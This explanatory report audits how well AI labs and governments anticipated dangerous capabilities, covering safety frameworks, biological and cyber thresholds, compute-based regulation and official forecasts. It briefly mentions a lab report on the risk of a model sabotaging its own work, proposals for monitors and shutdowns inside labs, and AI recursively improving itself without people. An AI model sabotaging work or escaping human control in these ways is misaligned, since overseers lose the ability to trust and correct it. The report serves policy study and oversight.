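The share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in late September 2026, when the pollsters repeated the questions with 7,613 adults. An auditor should therefore score the August and September answers separately.

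## Did labs see dangerous capabilities coming in time to prepare?

Labs have left a better written record of their expectations about dangerous capabilities than about progress in general. The leading companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, and an auditor can compare these with what later happened in two areas, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### How a framework turns foresight into a duty

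A capability threshold sets out what a lab should do once a capability arrives, but safeguards can take months to build. Most frameworks are therefore designed to give the lab some notice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve published frameworks had rules on how often to test models. Some versions of the frameworks have also required a safety margin below the threshold, or explicit forecasts.

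Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with both a testing schedule and a margin. It measured growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Staff had to repeat the tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold margin of effective compute below the threshold, so a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next tests and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

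How much time this gave labs to prepare depends on the pace of progress. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates shows effective compute growing 5.7- to 20-fold a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts seven to twelve months.

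In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to show a sixfold margin. It couldn't predict that confidently with its methods, so it had used rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing.

Anthropic then loosened the rules. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

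Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required each full round of testing to include informal forecasts of how far the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. An auditor could have scored these forecasts within months, since they concerned the same tasks on a known schedule. Anthropic hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, but the July 2026 version of the policy does not require them.

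Anthropic still has to look ahead in some ways. It would treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if it saw automation double the pace of progress, or expected it to. It must also publish risk reports every three to six months that include plans for monitoring and reducing the dangers. But neither rule requires staff to record what they expect the next model to be able to do.

OpenAI made the most direct promise to forecast. In its 2023 draft framework, it said it would forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". In the 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main duties depend on the capability level a model has already reached. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model rated "High", and while developing a model rated "Critical".

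Google DeepMind has relied on early-warning tests. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run them often enough to know before a model reached a dangerous level. If safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as making the tests more precise. The tests were still central to the next year's update, in which Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applied safeguards before models reached that level. However, the tests work only if a capability grows gradually enough for the lab to detect it before it becomes dangerous.

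| Lab | Early promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sixfold margin (2023), then informal forecasts of test results (by 2025) | No separate forecasting step; regular risk reports (2026) |
| OpenAI | Forecasts of risks, to gain lead time (2023) | Duties that depend on the level a model has reached (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Tests frequent enough to give notice (2024) | Early-warning tests, plus additional levels to track (2026) |

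Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

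In return, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports whether it has met them. By April 2026 it had met two, including launching experimental projects on computer security. The newer policy therefore gives an auditor more evidence of whether Anthropic is preparing, but less evidence of what it expects.

### Biological weapons: a warning in 2023, safeguards in 2025

Amodei's testimony contained an unusually clear warning about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts, and they found that models could help with some of the steps that require rare expertise, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to supply everything they could not yet provide, unless developers added safeguards, though he gave no probability.

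| Date | Event | Months after the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei warns the Senate | 0 |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first framework | 2 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic describes the stronger safeguards it plans | 15 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates them, under the name ASL-3 | 22 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI describes its preparations as its models approach "High" | 23 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI first applies its "High" biological rating | 24 |
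| April 2026 | Anthropic is still unsure whether its strongest model passes the threshold | 32 |

If the capability arrived when the labs introduced their safeguards, Amodei predicted it 22 months ahead by Anthropic's date and 24 months ahead by OpenAI's. Both dates are close to the start of the period he gave, July 2025 to July 2026. OpenAI itself gave much less notice, describing its preparations only about a month before it applied the rating. The typical AI Digest respondent had given that rating increase a 30% chance.

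Both labs had safeguards in place when they released the models. Anthropic had described its plan seven months earlier, including programs that check requests and answers in real time, monitoring afterwards, and exceptions for vetted users. These programs took real work to build, so the warning led to preparation.

But in the same month that Anthropic activated the standard, it narrowed the security part to exclude theft by employees with sophisticated access to its models. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that tricks to defeat the safeguards were more likely to cause this than theft. That may be correct, but an auditor should record that Anthropic had just made the standard easier to meet.

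The larger problem is that neither lab had established that its model could provide the feared help. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still said it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold for helping people who have basic training. If a capability counts as having arrived only once it is confirmed, an auditor can't calculate a lead time for biology.

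### What biosecurity experts expected

Most specialists expected rapid progress in biology later than Amodei did. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems until 2030 or later, but it had done so by early 2025.

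The participants also estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including the one measured by the virology test. The higher figure assumes all of those capabilities, so passing the virology test alone doesn't mean the risk has risen to 1.5%. A model can also do well on troubleshooting questions without being able to guide a novice through real laboratory work.

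Events are unlikely to show which risk estimate is better. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. The forecast about the virology test is much more useful to an auditor because it named a capability that evaluators could measure and it resolved quickly.

A lab that planned around the survey's typical answer could have left its biological safeguards until about 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs in place in 2025, so they did better than they would have by following expert opinion, whether or not their models were dangerous yet.

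### Cyberattacks: a vague warning and a clear arrival

The labs' warnings about cyberattacks were vaguer, but the capability was easier to confirm when it came. Amodei listed cybersecurity among the fields where people might misuse AI on a grand scale within two to three years. But he had no study like the one on biology to support this, and said only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible.

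In May 2025, Anthropic described the capability more precisely, as the ability to greatly improve or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, including by finding and combining previously unknown software flaws. It set no date or threshold, explaining that the right safeguards weren't yet clear and that defenders might benefit from the same capability. It said it would consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber capabilities or releasing them in phases.

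Anthropic saw early signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be very strong. According to Anthropic, staff were concerned enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before they made an early version widely available inside the company on 24 February 2026. In later tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Anthropic called this a "step-change" when it announced the model on 7 April.

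| Starting point | Lead time to internal use | Lead time to announcement | Weakness of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | 31 months | 32 months | Named a field but no specific capability |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | 9 months | 11 months | Named a capability but no date |

The capability arrived within the two to three years Amodei gave in his testimony, so an auditor could count the testimony as a correct prediction. It deserves only partial credit, because it was so broad that many different advances in hacking would have fitted it. The 2025 policy is better evidence that Anthropic knew what to look for, but it doesn't show how strong Anthropic expected the next model to be.

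Earlier test results gave mixed signals. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A success rate near zero can hide steady progress on the separate steps, as with the multi-step tasks in the debate about emergence. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce known software flaws from a description, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, so the failure rate fell by about half.

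Another benchmark, Cybench, had become too easy to show how large the jump was. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic gave it in each of ten attempts. Its general capabilities were about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, but that index doesn't measure hacking separately.

The date of arrival is also somewhat uncertain. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tested the model, reported that it could combine minor flaws into serious attacks. But Epoch AI points out that the number of flaws found may have risen sharply partly because spending on the search did too, and that earlier models might have found some of them. If so, part of the capability arrived before February 2026 and the true lead times were shorter.

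### How Anthropic released Mythos Preview

Anthropic didn't have the safeguards it wanted for a general release, so it kept the model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Automated monitors looked for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

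In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. The safeguards for general use came more than three months after staff began using Mythos Preview, and about two months after its announcement. Until then Anthropic relied on restricting access, which would have protected the public much less if another developer had released a similar model.

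Internal preparation was less complete. The 24-hour review was meant to prevent the model from damaging Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. Late in testing, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's framework didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement, had no threshold for cyberattacks, and neither did the July version. The company acted in time because its leaders chose to, and more commercially minded leaders could have released the model to everyone under the same policy without crossing a cyber threshold.

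OpenAI's framework has cyber thresholds, but they help only if the lab can tell when a model has crossed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the "High" threshold vague. It also warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it meets the threshold, which requires automating their work. In a later statement about critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it was applying the principle behind its 2025 biology preparations to models such as Astra.

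### When a lab can't rule a capability out

Anthropic could confirm the cyber capability because the model found real flaws, which developers could then fix. Nobody can safely run an equivalent end-to-end test for a biological weapon, so labs have to combine partial tests with expert judgement. A model may pass all the partial tests without being able to help anyone complete a weapon.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic activated its biological safeguards on this basis in May 2025. OpenAI also described its "High" rating for ChatGPT agent that July as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

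When a capability would be seriously dangerous, a lab can be right to add safeguards to a model that turns out to lack it. But an auditor who treats every such precaution as proof that the capability had arrived will overcount. If a lab adds safeguards to ten models, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, probably only about two are, and the auditor would wrongly count about eight others.

The date of a precaution also depends on how hard the lab's tests are, because models pass easy tests sooner, and the lab can then no longer rule out the capability. Amodei's lead time of 22 months may therefore reflect weak tests as well as capable models. His company made both the warning and the later decision, so the close match between them is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

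Anthropic (2026) defended its approach by saying that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Waiting for proof would have left models unprotected throughout this "zone of ambiguity". The safeguards also proved affordable, so they are worth using even if danger is fairly unlikely. Anthropic conceded, however, that because of its uncertainty it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

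Critics reply that the labs have too much freedom to decide what they can't rule out and what protection is enough. The critique of OpenAI's framework finds it very unclear how much assurance the company's safeguards against misuse must provide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), welcomes the additional capability levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. A lab with this much freedom could explain away its doubts whenever safeguards are expensive.

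Anthropic's decisions about automated research show why this worries critics. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Because of these doubts, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required, though it never formally treated the threshold as crossed.

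The thresholds have also changed while models were approaching them. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026, when staff were already using Mythos Preview. Five days later, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help". It replaced that wording in May. Anthropic logged both changes and said they brought the wording closer to what it had meant. The changes may be improvements, but an auditor still needs the original wording.

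Precautions can also give a lab less reason to find out whether a model really has a dangerous capability. Anthropic said that once it has safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. This is a reasonable use of a safety team's time, but it can mean that no one ever learns whether the original forecast was right.

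Trials with people can provide more direct evidence. In 2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. 77 superforecasters and experts predicted the results for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and said how different results would change their estimates of the danger. Recording this in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a trial afterwards, but trials are still too slow. Anthropic, which also supported a laboratory trial, found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

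## How well have regulators anticipated what they regulate?

Labs can rewrite their own thresholds within days, but a legislature may need years to pass a law and years more to bring it into force. A law therefore depends even more than a lab's thresholds on what its drafters expected AI to become. Regulators seldom publish those expectations as probabilities or dates, but an auditor can often infer them from the rules.

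A rule's implied forecast is whatever has to be true for the rule to work. Suppose a legislature orders safety tests, starting in three years, for every model that costs more than $100 million to train. The rule will work only if dangerous models still cost that much when the tests begin. If the legislature plans no review until year six, the forecast has to hold until then. If it also lets an official extend the tests to cheaper models, it has hedged against a fall in training costs.

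The people who voted for a rule may not have believed the forecast it implies. Some may have thought the figure far too high but accepted it to get a majority. An auditor can therefore judge whether the rule worked, but needs drafts, impact assessments or minutes to tell whether the outcome surprised anyone.

Some governments wait on purpose, so a late rule isn't always a sign of poor foresight. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

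### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Developers of a program for screening job applicants, which counted as high-risk, would have had heavy obligations, while developers of a spam filter would have had almost none. The draft had no category for a model that people could use for both purposes, so it would have worked well only if developers had kept building each AI system for a single purpose.

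OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 ten months earlier, so the Commission only needed to recognize that a general-purpose model already existed and that more would follow. In the terms used for labs, this was closer to a failure of detection than a failure of forecasting.

Europe had begun to consider general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT came out, so the common claim that ChatGPT forced it to deal with them is only partly true. A draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, mentioned these systems a year earlier, mainly to leave them outside the law. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the member states had negotiated a tougher text that would have applied some of the high-risk duties to them. The idea that the most capable models might be dangerous in themselves, whatever anyone built with them, came afterwards.

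| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | −19 |
| First Council draft to mention general-purpose systems | November 2021 | −12 |
| Council's agreed position | December 2022 | 0 |
| Parliament adds duties for foundation models | June 2023 | 6 |
| Political agreement, with a tier for systemic risk | December 2023 | 12 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
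| Duties for new general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 |
| Deadline for models already on the market | August 2027 | 56 |

Negotiators agreed on the new rules only a year after ChatGPT's release. Another 20 months passed before the duties began, and 12 more before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons grow about 24-fold over those 32 months. At the late-2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 400-fold, so a legislature that works at the same speed now has to anticipate much larger changes in capability.

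GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) classifies it as a model that meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. OpenAI could offer it for 29 months before the Act's duties for such models took effect, and had up to 53 months from its release to comply.

The Act's wording has also become dated. It regulates "models", which was a reasonable choice at the time, but Caputo argues that agents and larger systems built around models may replace models themselves as the main source of risk.

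### Why legislators count operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Both thresholds imply that dangerous capabilities will come from the models trained with the most compute.

There were good reasons to base regulation on training compute. Caputo explains that for several years more compute and data had reliably produced more capable models, and scaling laws allowed a rough prediction of the gain. Training at that scale needs huge numbers of scarce chips, which governments can track. Only a few rich companies can afford it, so the paperwork falls on firms that can handle it. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a compute rule can give regulators notice before there is a model to test.

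The tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds implies different expectations about timing. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, a leading lab's training compute would increase tenfold in one to a little over two years. The European threshold covered the best models of the day, while the American one rested on the assumption that regulators could wait for the next generation.

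The American threshold was never properly tested. Caputo notes that under the order, the Secretary of Commerce was meant to replace the 10^26 figure with a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before that happened. The first publicly known model above the threshold appears to have been xAI's Grok 3, released a month later.

California then adopted the same threshold, after its governor had warned against relying on it. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", as quoted in a California Assembly analysis of a later bill, SB 53, and said that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. He signed SB 53 a year after the veto. According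 to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

By then critics had begun to doubt the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Labs have since relied more on reasoning training, on text written by other models, and on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. These methods can add a lot of capability, but regulators' compute counts often leave them out. Caputo made a similar argument and suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits because good data was running out.

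That prediction now has a mixed record. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so Caputo described that period well. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. Compute thresholds still got weaker, because labs found ways to get more from the same number of operations.

### Leading models below the line

The clearest evidence against the 10^26 figure is Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of those models advanced the frontier.

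*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread from the next day, quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less", and relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 already counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so California can't bring these models back over the threshold by counting more carefully. Distillation might still make a difference if a regulator decided to count some of the teacher model's compute toward the small model's total.

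The law probably still covers Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But some duties apply to each model separately, such as publishing a report when releasing a new frontier model. Those duties wouldn't apply to a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company that kept every model under the threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

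An auditor can treat the threshold as a warning system and count its hits, misses and false alarms. A miss is a frontier-advancing model below the threshold, and a false alarm is a weak model above it. Anthropic's statement shows that the 10^26 threshold produced several misses in 2026, but "most" and "some" are too vague for calculating a miss rate. Regulators could calculate one if each lab gave them the training compute and capability score of every model it released.

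The European threshold of 10^25 operations did better, since a model at 9 × 10^25 is still nine times over it. The same figure is at issue in a Washington argument over a draft federal bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, as saying that Anthropic wrote the bill and that its 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks said on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

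Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened half of that case. If models that advance the frontier can use less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^27 would miss them. Sacks's worry about start-ups still holds, but a revenue test like California's would address it better than a higher threshold.

### Filters that can be revised

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one of the main papers arguing for compute thresholds, describes them as a first filter. Supporters never proposed them as a measure of danger. Under the paper's proposal, a model that crosses the threshold would trigger a notification and then closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs. The paper also says that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

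Treating a compute threshold as a first filter limits the harm from false alarms, since the developer only has to complete some forms and a round of tests, but it doesn't help with misses, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second filter. In the European Union, the Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. Caputo doubts how much this will help, because the AI Office has few staff and will need compute figures to decide which models to examine. California's definition has no such backup, so its law depends much more on the forecast behind its threshold.

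A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI also concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

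Better algorithms push the other way. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed line will miss new models that are as powerful as older ones above it. If efficiency doubles every d months, the compute needed for a given capability after m months is

compute needed = original compute / 2^(m/d)

About 37 months passed between Biden's order and Anthropic's disclosure. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of that period would take about 2 × 10^25 at the end. If it doubles every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate, the same capability would take about 1.2 × 10^25, close to the European threshold. Regulators therefore have to lower a compute threshold over time to keep covering the same capability, although they would have to raise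 it to keep supervising the same number of companies.

Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits an office with a fixed staff. But if the largest runs use about 10^27 operations, as Sacks says, the relative threshold would also be 10^26 and would miss the same Claude models.

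No government appears to have revised any of these figures by early December 2026. The American figure lapsed along with the order that contained it. California's law requires a regular review, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). By the start of 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions in light of new technology and thresholds used elsewhere. The department can only recommend changes, which need the Legislature's approval.

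The first review shows how easily new evidence can arrive too late. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology will consider only public comments received before 1 June 2026. Anthropic published its figure six months after that deadline, about four weeks before the recommendations were due. Even if the department considers the figure, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

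### Official scenarios and reports

In October 2023, before the first international summit on AI safety, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for frontier AI in 2030. It said they were not predictions and gave them no probabilities. If an auditor gave each one 20%, the logarithmic score would be 1.61 whichever came true, so scoring the set as a whole can't show forecasting skill. The auditor could still compare the capabilities in each scenario with what has happened so far.

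| Scenario for 2030 | Leading systems in the scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open models that do a wide range of tasks autonomously | Partly matched, though closed models got there first |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow tools, spread widely through business | Leading systems are much more general |
| AI "Wild West" | Moderately capable systems in many hands, some built for crime | Leading systems are stronger |
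| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Highly general systems that are very hard to evaluate | Closest match |
| AI Disappoints | Only a little beyond the systems of 2023 | Ruled out on capability |

The five scenarios covered a wide enough range that a department that planned for all of them would not have been surprised by the kind of AI that arrived. The date was less useful. Models too capable for their evaluators' tests were part of the most advanced scenario for 2030, but METR was already struggling to measure such models in 2026. The scenarios also covered ownership, public opinion and world politics, which an auditor can't fairly grade until 2030.

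The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, has been just as cautious about the pace of progress. In January 2025 it reported that some experts expected capabilities to advance slowly, others rapidly or extremely rapidly. The February 2026 edition considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Each list covers nearly every possible outcome, so neither is likely to turn out wrong, but neither gives a minister much help in setting a budget.

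The International AI Safety Report has changed its publication schedule more than its range of expectations. Writing for the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced o3 results strong enough that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note before publication. In October 2025 the group began issuing shorter updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up with new developments. More frequent updates are a sensible response to surprise, but they help governments notice new capabilities sooner rather than anticipate them.

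The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute presented this as a measurement, but extending the trend gives a baseline forecast.

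Britain's National Cyber Security Centre comes closest to publishing numerical probabilities. Like other British intelligence bodies, it uses words with fixed numerical meanings, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%. In May 2025 it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027. At the 30% midpoint, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.09 if no such attack happens by then and 0.49 if one does. Scoring it will first require deciding what counts as "advanced" and how much human involvement a "fully automated" attack can include.

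### How governments met Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 suddenly tested governments in this area. The company said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. The launch partners it named for Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, were all American. Other countries' governments depended on Anthropic to choose whom to brief and whom to admit to the project.

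Officials reacted quickly once they knew. In the week of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks to warn them about the danger. The UK AI Security Institute had access to the model and published test results within a week. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models' partial progress had therefore provided some warning before any model completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

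Britain could check Anthropic's claims for itself because it had spent more than two years building an institute with its own tests and agreements with the labs. It had prepared for such a model, even though nobody in the British government seems to have published a forecast of when one would arrive.

The United States issued a formal order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 14 weeks after its staff began using the model. According to AGORA's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order made AI-enabled cyber defence a priority for national security bodies, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and called for classified benchmarks of AI models. The timing suggests that the order was a reaction to Mythos Preview, although work on it may have started earlier. Classified benchmarks could help officials detect the next such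 model before its developer announces it, but outsiders won't be able to check whether they did.

Europe's written warning was better. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, names cyber offence as one of four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model should assess. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine months later, its own framework still had no cyber threshold. But the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, four months after the announcement. The Act's duties also apply only to models that companies place on the European market, so a model kept for a small group of selected users may fall outside them.

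| | Expected the danger in writing | Had its own tests | Binding rules in force by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, without a date | Little sign of any | Yes, but not yet enforceable |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with a rough probability for a related event | Yes | None specific to frontier models |
| United States (federal) | In general terms | Some | None |

The last column is weak partly because governments forecast their own laws poorly. In early 2025, Caputo listed a promised British bill on frontier AI among the measures that might pass that year. Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

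### Duties that would create a record

A few newer rules require developers to look ahead. Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations, even if training isn't finished. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the model's total training compute before a large training run begins. This amounts to a legal duty to forecast compute, but not capabilities, which companies have to discover rather than plan.

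The Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to divide each risk into tiers of severity and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused.

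An auditor could score such estimates with the CRPS. But the company defines the tiers and decides when a model has passed one, so it can improve its score by rewording a tier. Outsiders may also never see the estimates, because signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risk. The AI Office could solve both problems by keeping the original wording and releasing each estimate once its period has ended.

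California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These documents will help show how well companies detect what their current models can do, because they record what each company thought and when, but the law doesn't require companies to predict what comes next. The state's annual review of its definitions may be more valuable, because it requires a regulator to state in writing each year whether its own threshold still works. *Trust but Verify* reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

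The White House accord on superintelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds little. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

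The reported commitments do not include written forecasts of what a company's next models will be able to do. Auditors could still request dated forecasts and compare them with later tests. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the signatories agreed to develop standards and best practices, and that a discussion of perplexity could contribute. A shared limit on loss would at least require each lab to predict when it would reach that limit.

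Legislators have also begun to name a capability that they don't believe exists yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more powerful successors without people, as a separate kind of catastrophic risk. In the same week, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. Some people described in the piece think recursive self-improvement could come as early as the summer of 2027. If it does come then, the federal bill will have preceded it by about eight months, less time than the AI Act's negotiators needed to reach agreement after ChatGPT.

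## How could an institution's foresight be audited fairly?

Auditing an institution's foresight would be new in AI, but economic forecasters have done it for years. A 2011 law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official economic forecasts, to report every year on how accurate they were. The OBR must also explain why results differed from its forecasts, according to a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

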